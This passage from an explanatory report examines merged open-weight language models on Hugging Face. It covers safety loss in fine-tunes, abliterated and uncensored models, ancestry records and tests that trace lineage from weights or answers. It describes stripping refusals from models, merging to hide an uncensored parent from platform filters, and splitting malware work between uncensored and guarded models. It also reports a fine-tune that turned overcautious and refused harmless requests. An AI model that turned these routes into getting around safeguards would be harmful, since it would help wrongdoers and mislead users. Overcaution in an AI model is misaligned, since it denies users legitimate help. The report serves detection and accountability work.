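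The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, while the four Qwen models gained 0.7. Individual results varied far more. A Qwen coding model lost 13.5 points. Another Qwen model, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 but became overcautious, scoring 29.7 points worse on a test of whether models accept harmless requests. One of the Llama "descendants" was actually the pretrained model, which never had the developer's chat training, and it scored 17.5 points below the chat model. A fine-tune that lost 14.2 points had therefore fallen most of the way to the score of a model without safety training.

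The openly abliterated Llama model, whose refusals had been deliberately removed, lost only 1.9 points. Several fine-tunes made for other purposes lost more, including a function-calling assistant that lost 5.7. It is doubtful, though, that these scores show which model would be the worse parent for a merge. Every model received a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests politely, which may have restored refusals that ordinary users of the abliterated model would never see. The three automated judges also gave the same label to only 22.4% of the answers, and relying on a single judge could reverse the conclusion about whether the repair seemed to help safety.

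Han and Takahashi started from about 2,700 descendants of four popular small models and favoured those with detailed descriptions, so their averages do not estimate how many public fine-tunes are weakened. Their list of methods includes fine-tuning and direct edits of weights but not merges. Results for larger models were also mixed, with four descendants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model slightly safer than the original release on general harmful requests but 8.4 points worse on requests for help with cyberattacks. The results do suggest that a fine-tune's label is a poor guide to how much refusal it has left, so someone who avoids every parent tagged "uncensored" can still merge in a model that lost most of its safeguards when it was fine-tuned for coding.

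### Growth in 2026

Both surveys end in the summer of 2025. In May 2026, WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to a University of Nebraska research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, they outnumbered models uncensored in other ways. In July 2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had found three times as many models trained on uncensored data as abliterated ones. The order seems to have reversed within a year, although the counts may not be comparable, because the study counted compressed copies of abliterated models separately and a search of the site's listings presumably includes them.

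Easier tools are the most likely cause. An AI security executive told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that people can now do it on a laptop costing about $400. One program automates the whole edit with two lines of instructions and may finish within minutes. Sokhansanj found that the monthly increase in uncensored models had slowed by August 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new releases to modify. The later figures suggest the slowdown did not last, at least for abliterated models.

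The reports contain much less about how the models are used. Sokhansanj counts downloads, and WYSU relays anecdotes from X, a cybercrime forum and a chat room. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* comes closest to observing use. It traces 98 open uncensored models to 52 commercial web applications, using settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Adult role play was the most common service, offered by 37 applications, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Of 16,106 listings collected from three underground forums, 32 mentioned uncensored models. These numbers don't separate merges from other uncensored models, so they can't show whether criminals or companies prefer merges.

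### What merging adds to the risk

Thousands of uncensored models are already available, so merging probably gives a determined wrongdoer little that is new. They can download a model that complies with almost any request, or abliterate one in minutes. In the cybercrime study's sample, merges complied slightly less often than models that were abliterated or trained on uncensored data. Merging may even be counterproductive, since a parent model with its safeguards intact can bring back some refusals.

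The strongest argument that merging adds risk is that it can give uncensored models skills they lack. Uploaders say they do this. The study describes a merge of two uncensored models with one chosen for its reasoning, and another that took reasoning from Meta's Llama 2 chat model and vulgar language from an uncensored model. These are the uploaders' own claims, and Hitit and colleagues found that most merging methods bring little benefit with the mixed models people find online. The argument is also weaker because abliteration is easy, so someone who wants an uncensored specialist can remove the specialist's refusals directly and keep all of its skill. However, abliteration may fail on some models, and combining two skills in one model still requires further training or a merge. Neither survey measured how often merging succeeds where removing refusals alone would have failed.

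A wrongdoer also does not need a single model that is both uncensored and skilled. Sokhansanj cites a team that drafted simple ransomware with an uncensored model and then had a stronger model with safeguards improve it. Splitting the task this way can let a wrongdoer use a skilled model that refuses some requests, including a commercial model whose weights outsiders cannot merge.

Merging matters more for people who did not ask for an uncensored model. Someone may choose a merge because it writes good dialogue, or build a customer service tool on it because it scores well on reasoning tests. If the merge has lost its refusals, they get harmful answers where the original release would probably have refused, and they may have no reason to test for this. Han and Takahashi describe organisations in this position that download public models without knowing how the models were trained.

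Once such a merge exists, copying can spread it widely. Compressed models in the cybercrime study kept most of their parents' compliance, and a few accounts on Hugging Face produce large numbers of compressed copies. A merge that one of these accounts compresses could reach many people who never see its original page. A third of the uncensored models in the study, 3,826 in all, were also available on five other platforms. But copying spreads every kind of uncensored model in the same way, so merging adds to the reach only by creating new models that appeal to different users. Neither survey measures how many downloads those new models account for.

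The argument that merging hides a model's origin is weaker at present, because uploaders have little reason to hide anything. When *Consiglieres in the Shadow* appeared, Hugging Face acted on uncensored models only after users reported them, and just 16.5% of those in the study carried the site's warning label for adult content. People search for the word "uncensored", so advertising a model as uncensored brings downloads. Applications can also hide a model's origin without merging. One erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users renamed its two uncensored models, and the researchers identified them from discussions among its users.

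That would change if platforms began to remove uncensored models. An uploader could then merge one with an ordinary model from the same family and describe the result as a storytelling model, which a keyword filter would allow. Re-uploading the same file under a harmless name would take even less effort, but a platform could catch it by comparing files. It could not catch a merge that way, because averaging changes the weights throughout the file. The developer of the two-line abliteration program told NPR that he is already working to keep it available if platforms take abliterated models down.

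How much merging adds to the risk for unsuspecting users depends on the share of merges without a warning label that comply with harmful requests far more often than the original release. Neither survey measures this. Almost all the models Sokhansanj sampled were advertised as lacking refusals, and the cybercrime study's dozen merges came from models it had already classed as uncensored. A better survey would sample merges at random from the whole site, whatever their descriptions, and test each alongside the release it came from, though identifying that release depends on what the uploader recorded.

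## What uploaders record about a merged model's ancestry

People who want to know which release a merge on Hugging Face came from usually check its model card first. The site also draws family trees from these cards, so the card and the tree both depend on what the uploader, or a tool the uploader used, recorded.

### How the site builds a family tree

A model card begins with a block of metadata, short fields such as the licence and languages that software can read, followed by ordinary text for people. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, uploaders name a model's parent in a metadata field called base_model, and list two or more parents for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge, unless the uploader states the relation in a second field. The parents appear on the model's page, and users can search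 for models by parent.

Uploaders don't have to record any of this. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells beginners that publishing a model does not require a card, and that a card need not have every section. The family tree also does not use the card's text. If an uploader names both parents in a paragraph but leaves the metadata field empty, readers can see what the parents are, but the merge does not turn up in a search for models made from either one.

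### What MergeKit fills in

According to its code (Goddard, 2024), MergeKit drafts a model card that lists the parents in the base_model field and adds the tags "merge" and "mergekit". The draft also names the merging method, links to the parents and reproduces the whole recipe. If the uploader leaves it unedited, it can be a better record than the family tree, because anyone who can still download the parents could use the recipe to repeat the merge and compare the result.

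The draft's parent field can be incomplete, though, because the program lists a parent there only if it recognises the name as that of a model on Hugging Face. If the parent is a folder on the user's own computer, its path appears in the text and the recipe but not in the field. If someone merges an uncensored model with one whose safeguards are intact, saves the result in a folder, and later merges that folder with a third, public model, the final card's parent field contains only the third model. The site may well present the merge as a plain fine-tune of that model, even though nobody tried to hide anything.

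The field can also list too many models. For methods such as TIES, the program lists the base model along with the models being merged, so a TIES merge of two fine-tunes appears to have three parents, one of which is the ancestor of the other two. The draft has no entry for the licence, so the uploader has to choose one.

### Missing parents and attempts to add them

Even Arcee, the company that maintains MergeKit, has published a merge without listing its parents in the field. The header of *arcee-ai/PMC_LLaMA_Vicuna_13B_Slerp*, a blend of a medical model and the chat model Vicuna, contains only a licence and some tags. The tags include both parents' names, and the text links to both models, so a reader can find them easily.

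Hugging Face's staff have tried to fill such gaps. *Extracting Insights from Model Cards Using Open Large Language Models*, by the site's machine-learning librarian, describes sending out many automated requests to add the missing field, using information from the text of the cards. In *add base model metadata*, the staff member davanstrien proposed the same addition to an official IBM release so that the links between models would be visible, and the release's maintainers accepted it. Users have made similar requests. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, a user who wanted to "trace the genealogy of merged models" asked for the addition on a merged model, and its owner accepted. These repairs need the owner's agreement, and automated ones also need a card whose text already names the parents. Neither kind can recover a parent that the uploader never mentioned.

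A user-made tool that draws family trees looks for parents in several places. XR describes the order in *Merge multiple sources of parent models instead of picking the highest priority*. The tool first reads the base_model field, then looks for tags that resemble model names, and then checks two kinds of recipe file that a merge's page may include. It stops at the first source that lists a parent. XR suggested combining all the sources, and a reply called the results redundant. They often would be, but in the example of the saved folder, the field lists one parent, so the tool would stop before it reached the recipe. The recipe contains the folder's path, which shows that a model is missing but doesn't identify it.

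### A map of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to map the whole site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and the text of the 1.25 million cards that existed, and linked two models wherever the metadata of one named the other as its parent. A few months earlier, Stalnaker (2025) had examined 760,460 models in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, because little was known about how models on the site depend on one another.

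Laufer and colleagues give as one example an IBM language model with 146 recorded derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, but the tree reached five generations. Across the site, the researchers counted 191,072 fine-tuning links and 10,965 chains of three consecutive fine-tuning steps.

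They left merges out of the main analysis and give no total for them, saying only that merges are "considerably more rare" than the other kinds of derivative. In a separate measurement of family depth, they included merges but followed only the first parent listed for each, and some chains reached almost 40 generations. Hugging Face's documentation does not assign any meaning to the order of parents. If an uploader listed the uncensored parent second, the chain would omit it.

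### Looser licences and shorter cards

The child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of 320,065 recorded parent–child pairs. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences to best fit the direction of these changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order. Licences that companies write for their own models, such as those for Google's Gemma and most of Meta's Llama models, come early in the order, while Apache 2.0 and several others with few restrictions come later. The Gemma licence requires people who pass on a modified model to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. When uploaders of derivatives drop this licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms.

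A later section covers whether an uploader may legally change a model's licence, but the change also removes a clue for anyone tracing the model. A Gemma licence on a card points to the model's origin even if the parent field is empty, while an MIT licence could belong to almost any model. Merges complicate this further because a model on the site has only one licence, and two parents from the same family may by then have different ones.

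Derivatives also had shorter cards than their parents. The average parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these words only on fine-tunes and adapters, and concluded that they come from the tools for making those, not from merging tools. But MergeKit's drafts don't contain either phrase, so the count misses every MergeKit card that the uploader left unedited.

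A short card can still be a good record of ancestry. MergeKit's draft may name every parent and the recipe in a few hundred characters, while a big release's long card may be mostly about test scores and intended uses. A missing card is worse, and a third of the models had none. Laufer and colleagues observe that models with recorded relatives almost always have cards, while the rest lack them far more often. For descendants this is close to true by definition, because a model without a card has no place to name its parent. Some apparently unrelated models may therefore be derivatives, including merges, whose uploaders wrote nothing.

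Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more closely in their metadata than either resembled the parent, which they interpret as a sign that derivatives change in the same direction. Part of the effect may come from how the metadata is recorded, since siblings share a tag naming their parent and the parent does not have that tag. Whatever the cause, similar metadata might suggest that two models belong to the same family, but it is a poor way to tell which came first.

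### How common recorded merges are

Cebrian (2026) used the same July 2025 snapshot in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* to study how the ability to handle images spread among language models. The paper reports 3.02 million recorded links, an average of 1.6 per model. This is surprising because each model in a family tree has at most one parent, so there must be fewer links than models. Merges can raise the number, but they can't account for this average if they are as rare as Laufer and colleagues found. Some links may have been counted twice, since Hugging Face has used both a general tag for a model's parent and a more specific tag that also gives the relation. Neither paper reconciles the 3.02 million links with the 191,072 fine-tuning links.

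Cebrian also counted links by type for parents that generate text, the kind of model that this topic mostly concerns.

| Relation to a text-generating parent | Recorded links |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 22,928 |
| Merge | 11,594 |
| Compressed copy | 10,487 |
| Adapter | 97 |

If every merge had two parents, 11,594 links would correspond to about 5,800 merges, or one for every four fine-tunes. Merges can be common among chatbots even if they are rare on the site as a whole, which also hosts image, speech and classification models. But the table covers only about 45,000 of the 3.02 million links, and its count of 97 adapters is implausibly low for such a popular format. The table presumably leaves out models with missing labels, so the true proportions could be quite different.

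Cebrian warns that uploaders themselves report the links between models and probably leave some out. About 60% of the models that handle both images and text had no recorded parent, and it is unclear how many were new and how many had a parent that the uploader didn't list. The same doubt applies to any merge with no recorded ancestors.

Because Hugging Face's metadata often doesn't show whether a model was derived from another, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) checked a small group of models by hand for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face and could use its internal download records to identify the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025. These 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads. Four trained annotators looked up whether each one was derived from another model, consulting papers and code repositories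 when the model card was not enough.

Merged models received 3.8% of the downloads in this group in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. These figures include image generators as well as language models. Over a similar period, the share of downloads that went to models without a documented licence rose from 17.3% (up to 2022) to 31.2% (2025). Hand checking is more reliable than the parent field, but the 2,875 models checked are about 0.15% of those on the site, and a hobbyist's merge will rarely be among the 200 most downloaded in any week.

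### Why merges turn the tree into a network

In a family with only fine-tunes, each model's ancestry is a single line back to the original release. A merge joins two branches, and its descendants inherit both lines. The family then forms a directed acyclic graph, a network in which every link runs from an older model to a newer one, so no model can be its own ancestor.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could end up connected in one network. Two models can be connected without either descending from the other. If someone merges a fine-tune of release X with a fine-tune of release Y, the merge descends from both releases, but the other fine-tunes of X still don't descend from Y.

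The network makes "the number of derivatives of release X" ambiguous. Suppose X and Y are chat models that two companies trained from the same pretrained model, and each has three fine-tunes. Someone merges one of X's fine-tunes with one of Y's, listing X's fine-tune first, and other people publish ten compressed copies of the merge. How many of the 17 derivatives (six fine-tunes, one merge and ten copies) belong to X depends on the counting rule.

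| Counting rule | Derivatives of X | Derivatives of Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each model under every ancestor | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Follow only the first parent listed | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Split merges and their copies equally | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Leave out merges and their descendants | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The first rule is the right one for someone who has found a problem in X and wants to know which models might share it. But adding the two totals would count 11 models twice. The same mistake is possible within a single family. The pretrained model behind X and Y has 19 descendants, and a program that counted routes instead of models would count the merge and its copies twice, once through X and once through Y.

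Following only the first parent gives a simple total, but it credits Y with three derivatives when fourteen contain some of its weights. Splitting the credit equally might suit a ranking of the most influential developers. Longpre and colleagues face a similar choice with downloads, which they assign either to the downloaded model or to its base model. Assigning a merge's downloads to its base models also requires a rule for dividing the credit.

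None of these rules accounts for how much of X remains. A merge with half of X's changes and one with a sixteenth both count as one derivative. X can therefore have many descendants without many of them behaving like X, including when X is an uncensored model. Estimating how much of X remains in a descendant requires the recipe of every merge between the two, which the parent field does not include.

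### How quickly a record breaks down

Small gaps in the cards add up over several generations. A model produced by four generations of two-parent merges has up to 30 ancestors: two parents, four grandparents, eight great-grandparents and 16 in the generation before that. Identifying them all takes up to 15 cards, which are those of the model, its parents, its grandparents and its great-grandparents. The cards of the 16 earliest ancestors aren't needed because the great-grandparents' cards list them.

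Suppose each card has a 90% chance of naming both parents, independently of the others. A path from the model back to one of the 16 earliest ancestors runs through four cards, so it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being intact. The whole ancestry is intact only if all 15 cards are complete, which has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵). These results depend heavily on the 90% figure, which is an assumption because none of the surveys measured how many merges have complete cards.

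| Chance that one card is complete | One four-step path intact | Whole ancestry intact |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 86% |
| 90% | 66% | 21% |
| 70% | 24% | 0.5% |

The two columns apply to different tasks. One intact path is enough to confirm that a merge has a particular uncensored ancestor. Ruling out any uncensored ancestor requires all 15 cards and knowing whether each of the 30 models is uncensored. If 90% of cards are complete and the rest name neither parent, somebody tracing the model would on average find about 21 of its 30 ancestors and miss more than five of the 16 earliest.

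Real cards are not independent. One enthusiast may have made many of the merges in a family, and someone who always keeps MergeKit's draft will leave a good record throughout. If all 15 cards were complete or incomplete together, the whole ancestry would be intact 90% of the time, so 21% may be too pessimistic for such a family. But uploaders who want to avoid attention will leave out the uncensored parent and name the others, and that one omission can matter more than a dozen accidental gaps. Ancestors may also occur more than once, which reduces the number of cards and gives a tracer several routes to the same model.

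### Following a flaw through a family

Someone can also trace from a flawed model to everything made from it. Hugging Face's search finds models that name the flawed one as a parent, but the person then has to repeat the search for each of those models and for their descendants. Gaps are harder to notice in this direction because the search doesn't show descendants whose uploaders left out the connection, whereas someone who starts from a merge can see that its card names no parents.

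Benchmark contamination would be a good test of tracing through ancestry records. A model is contaminated if its training data included questions from a test later used to measure it, which inflates its score. A merge of that model could inherit some of the inflation, and people looking for a strong parent might then choose it for their own merges. Contamination could plausibly have spread this way in early 2024, when merges ranked high on the Open LLM Leaderboard and people picked parents by their scores. A high score alone would not be evidence of contamination, because merging can also improve a model.

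An investigator would first need evidence that the parent was contaminated, such as its training data or a sharp drop in its score on new questions of the same difficulty. They would then need the complete parent lists and recipes for each generation, to see how much of the contaminated model went into each merge. Finally, they would need to test the descendants, since some may contain too little of the parent for the flaw to matter. The same steps would apply to missing refusals, with a set of harmful requests in place of the new questions. None of the studies described here traces a known flaw, whether contamination or missing refusals, through several generations of merges in this way.

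A person can run a few hundred prompts on a suspect merge in an afternoon, but cannot reconstruct a parent model that existed only in a folder on somebody's laptop. Where the ancestry is missing from the model cards, the remaining evidence is in the merge's own weights and answers.

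## Tests that infer ancestry from weights or answers

A merge with an empty or false model card can still carry evidence of its origin, because descendants start from their parents' weights and usually change them only slightly. An investigator wants to know whether the model descends from a known release and how, for example through a single fine-tune or a merge of several releases. So far, people have mostly worked this out by hand after a dispute began. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a case from July 2025, when an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had compared the spread of the weights in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, while unrelated models typically reach 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat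 it.

The available tests differ in how much access they need.

| Kind of test | What the tester needs | What the test reads |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | The weights of both models | How similar the weights are |
| Internal activity | The weights, and a computer that can run both models | How the layers respond to the same texts |
| Text probabilities | An interface that reports how likely the model finds a given text | Traces of training data that a child inherits |
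| Answers | Ordinary chat access | Similar wording and reactions |
| Planted fingerprint | Usually chat access, and a secret that the developer built in before release | A reply that only descendants should give |

Anyone can download the weights of a public merge and run every kind of test on them. The last three kinds matter most when a company runs a merge behind its own website without naming the model.

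### Comparing weights

Two independent developers, Bin Adil and Aamir, built modelDNA to make such comparisons routine. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape and compares these samples directly. It also compares the spread of weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale signals between layers, and the singular values of some weight matrices, which summarise a matrix's overall structure. It then estimates the probability that the model descends from one of the 37 base models in its database.

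Shared ancestry is easy to detect from weights. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B, which stores each weight in roughly four bits instead of 16, had a similarity of 0.998 to the original on a scale where 1 means the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. On 13 public models with documented parents, modelDNA identified the right parent every time, and it reported no match in any of 107 wrong pairings.

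All 107 wrong pairings in the benchmark matched models from different families. Bin Adil and Aamir left out wrong parents from the right family because those models are still related. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the hard comparison for an uncensored merge, which is between a release and an uncensored copy of that release. If two candidates from one family score almost equally, the tool reports a tie.

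One of the 13 models, AlphaMonarch-7B, had merges in its ancestry. The tool identified the model's family but did not flag the merging, because it reports a suspected merge only when two parents come from different families. Averaging requires parents with a common ancestor, so this check would miss most merges too.

### Recovering a merge's recipe

With a list of possible parents, weights can reveal much more. Since a simple merge is a weighted sum, each of its sampled weights should equal the same weighted sum of the parents' samples:

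y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here y is the merge's samples, each x is a candidate's samples, and each α is that candidate's share of the merge. Fitting the shares directly would mostly return noise, because fine-tunes of one release are nearly identical. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require the shares to add up to one, which lets them subtract the release's samples from all the others and fit only the differences. These differences, called task vectors, usually point in quite different directions.

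The example below uses invented numbers to show how three weights differ from their values in the release. The merge is an equal average of A and B. Model C is a close relative of A that was not used in the merge.

| Weight | Parent A | Parent B | Merge | Relative C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| Second | 0 | +6 | +3 | +1 |
| Third | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

When the candidates are A and B, the fit assigns each a 50% share and reproduces the merge exactly. When C replaces A, the fit assigns about 58% to C, 42% to B and almost nothing to the release, and it reproduces the merge fairly well. An investigator who didn't have A on the list could easily mistake C for a parent.

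Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three real cases. NeuralPipe-7B is a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes whose shares vary from layer to layer. The fit recovered the published shares in the attention layers to within 0.048. For Monarch-7B, a three-parent DARE-TIES merge, the fit gave shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For AlphaMonarch, the fit gave the true immediate ancestor a share of 1.000 and two decoys roughly zero. But when the candidate list held earlier ancestors instead of the immediate one, the fit assigned 44% to a grandparent, a share that matches no actual merge recipe.

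The tool did not classify Monarch as a merge, even though its estimated shares were nearly perfect. It classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. Monarch reached 21.9%, partly because DARE's random deletions add noise. Lowering the threshold enough to include Monarch would also misclassify some ordinary fine-tunes, since one that merely resembles a candidate reaches about 25%. A merge with further training reaches only about 40%, so the margin is narrow.

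None of these cases involved a parent known to be uncensored, and such a parent may be harder to spot. Many uncensored models are light edits of a release, and two people who remove refusals from the same release in the same way probably produce similar changes. The fit might then show that an uncensored parent contributed, but not which one. Two of Monarch's parents were nearly indistinguishable in this way, with a correlation of 0.987 between their task vectors.

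Compression makes it harder to detect a small share of an uncensored parent in a merged model. Suppose compression rounds weights to levels 0.01 apart, and the uncensored parent typically differs from the original release by 0.0001 per weight. Sampling half a million weights would average out much of the rounding error, but the estimated share would still be uncertain by about four percentage points. A half share would be clear, but a one-sixteenth share, left after four generations of dilution, would be hard to distinguish from zero. If the parent differed by 0.0005 per weight, the uncertainty would fall to about one point.

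### Checking a claimed parent

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test for formal disputes, in which a developer claims that somebody else's model descends from theirs. A trusted examiner receives the weights of both models, the weights from which the parent itself started, and a set of test questions. The examiner then constructs an artificial third model:

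θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_parent − θ_child

θ_0 is the parent's own starting point, so the artificial model represents what changed between parent and child. If the claim is true, the child's answers and the artificial model's answers should together account for the parent's. For language models, the examiner asks 300 questions from six datasets and collects five answers to each. Small neural networks, trained on pairs whose relationship is known, turn the answers into a score.

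The test recognised 97% of true pairs in a family of Llama-3.1-8B models and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated pairs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the figures were 99% and 1%, and for 20 models from four other families they were 98 to 99% and 1 to 3%. Scores fall with each generation. Among image classifiers, they peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models mostly stayed below 0.2. Shang and colleagues used siblings as stand-ins for grandparents among language models, so it is less certain how the score falls across generations of those models.

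The Qwen collection includes some merged models, but the paper gives no separate accuracy for them. It lists merging among the things an adversary might do to a stolen model, without testing it as an attack. The arithmetic suggests a problem. If the child is an equal merge of parent A and parent B, both fine-tuned from θ_0, the formula gives:

θ_Δ = θ_0 + ½τ_A − ½τ_B

The artificial model contains the reverse of half of B's changes, and nothing in A's history accounts for them. The paper's theorem also assumes that the difference between parent and child comes from fine-tuning the parent, which is not true of a merge. The test could therefore reject a genuine parent, but an experiment is needed to show whether it does.

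### Rebuilding a whole family tree

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) proposed the task of reconstructing an entire model family, including which model came from which, from weights alone. Its method, MoTHer, connects models whose weights are close and uses the shape of the weight distribution to infer which came first.

A tree cannot show a merge's second parent, and distances between weights can also mislead. If two fine-tunes have task vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, their equal average lies 0.71 from the release and from each parent, so distance does not favour any of the three. An equal merge of three such fine-tunes lies 0.58 from the release and 0.82 from each parent, so a method that links each model to its nearest neighbour would record the merge as a plain fine-tune of the release.

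*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) notes that the closest models are not always parent and child. It adds special rules for merges, duplicates and compressed copies, and estimates that over 60% of the links between models are undocumented.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds trees without access to any weights. The method needs an interface that reports the probability a model assigns to each word of a given text. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and its children inherit part of that increase. If a model was trained on mathematics and its child was then trained on translation, only the translation examples should become more probable from parent to child, while both kinds should become more probable from the original release to the child. The method scores each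 possible parent by taking the largest increase and subtracting either the next largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is bigger. It then finds the tree with the highest total score.

The researchers made all the test models themselves, using three pretrained models and seven tasks. They built 25 trees from five designs, four of which had seven models and one nine, and every descendant was a fine-tune. Their main method identified the right parent for 74% of models when they had the actual training examples, and for 55.8% when they had only similar ones. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven. A reference method that compared weights found every link in every tree, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

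Those figures assume that the tester knows the original model and all the training tasks, and that no model in the family is missing. Public merges can violate the last assumption, because some have parents that nobody published. Ogawa and colleagues also explicitly exclude merging. A merge of a mathematics model and a translation model should assign lower probability to the mathematics examples, and higher probability to the translation examples, than its mathematics parent does. The method treats this pattern as a sign that two models are cousins on separate branches, so it would probably tend to rule out the real parent.

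### Comparing internal activity and answers

Some tests run the models and compare their internal activations. *FNF* (2026) looks for groups of units that are active together and matches these patterns across models. It linked EvoLLM-JP-7B, a public merge, to its three parent models. One merge is a small sample, but few other tests have identified several parents of a real merge.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses the refusal direction as a fingerprint, comparing a suspect model's direction with those of known releases. The method assigned all 76 derivatives tested to the correct one of six families. The margin between the correct family and the runner-up was smallest for merges, averaging 0.796, compared with 0.951 for compressed copies. Similarity between merges and their base models ranged from 0.67 to 0.79, while similarity between models trained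 independently by different organisations was below 0.1.

Evidence of ancestry is weaker when a tester can only send questions to a model. Ogawa and colleagues describe a test that compares the next words two models predict and checks whether they agree more than unrelated control models do. Another test builds a family tree from the similarity of generated texts. Neither shows which model came first. Similar answers can also arise without descent, through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's output. Distillation passes on behaviour but no weights, so tests that compare weights miss it.

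*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) runs its experiments on *LeafBench*, a collection of 149 models that includes merges, which makes it a better testing ground than a set of fine-tunes alone. The paper also notes that some query tests need the original model's weights as well as the suspect's answers, which is easy when the original is an open-weight release. *SRAF* (2025) uses the original's weights to search for unusual prompts that a model and its descendants answer alike. It tested eight ways of merging Llama-2-7B with WizardMath-7B, and the prompts carried over well to the merged models when the search had used one of the actual parents.

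### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can also prepare for later disputes by training a secret into the model before publishing it, such as a fixed reply to an odd prompt. Anyone who knows the secret can then test a suspected descendant through ordinary chat access. Several studies have measured how much merging with an unmarked model weakens the secret.

*Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) compared a watermark in compressed weights with a fingerprint planted through instruction training. The success rate for verifying the watermark fell below 0.5 in every good merge. The fingerprint's rate stayed above 0.5 unless the merge had stopped working properly. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reported that over 60% of the 1,024 fingerprints planted in Llama-3.1-8B survived merging when the marked model made up at least half of the result.

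How well a secret survives merging depends heavily on its type. *DNF* (2026) found that secrets made of ordinary-looking questions had largely vanished when the marked parent's share was 0.5 under task arithmetic or 0.6 under TIES, while secrets using rare words survived much better. *CTCC* (2025) got worse results for both types, with ordinary questions failing even when the marked parent made up 80% of the merge and rare words failing in some Llama merges. Survival also depends on which model carries the mark. *MergePrint* (2024), which proposes a fingerprint designed to survive merging, found that marks in Llama-2-7B-Chat lasted considerably longer than marks in WizardMath when the two models were merged.

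These experiments may be too pessimistic about tracing a merge to its release, because they pair a marked model with an unmarked one. If the release itself carries the fingerprint, an uncensored copy and a storytelling fine-tune made from it both inherit the mark, and averaging them leaves it at full strength unless their own training disturbed it. Averaging dilutes the mark when one parent comes from the pretrained model behind the release and never had it. The fingerprint cannot identify the uncensored parent, because every descendant of the release inherits it.

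### Which release, which uncensored parent, and whether it refuses

A weight comparison may show beyond reasonable doubt that a merge descends from a certain Llama release, but it doesn't show how the merge behaves, because the intact release and all its uncensored copies would give almost the same result. An investigator can identify the uncensored parent only if that parent, or a very similar model, is among the candidates. modelDNA's database holds base models, so the investigator would have to add likely uncensored ones from the thousands on Hugging Face.

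Knowing the uncensored parent still doesn't settle how the merge behaves, since dilution may have brought its refusals back.

Xu and Sheng suggest that their fingerprint can answer both questions, because its similarity fell to 0.47 and 0.50 in two models whose refusals someone had removed. But in the same study, a model trained on another's answers scored 0.57 and one compressed by deleting weights scored 0.30, so a low score does not show that someone deliberately removed refusals. The two uncensored models were also versions of Llama 3, while the paper's list of base models includes Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3, which may explain part of the drop. Merges scored between the uncensored models and ordinary fine-tunes, so a merge that scores 0.68 may have lost refusals or may only mix two different refusal directions.

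To find out whether a merge refuses harmful requests, someone has to send it some and judge the answers, even if its ancestry is known. This test requires only chat access, with no model card, candidate list or secret, but the choice of prompts and judge affects the result, as the earlier experiments showed. If a merge fails, its ancestry shows which parents and siblings to test next.

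## Who is responsible for a merged model under laws, licences and platform rules

If a merged model answers harmful requests, the responsibility to document it, test it or take it down could fall on the developer of the original release, the person who merged the models, the site that hosts the result, or a company that builds a product on it. The European and American laws described here put most of the duties on large original developers, who have no control over the merge, and almost none on the person who made it.

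### The EU test for people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's working interpretation, set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), is that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

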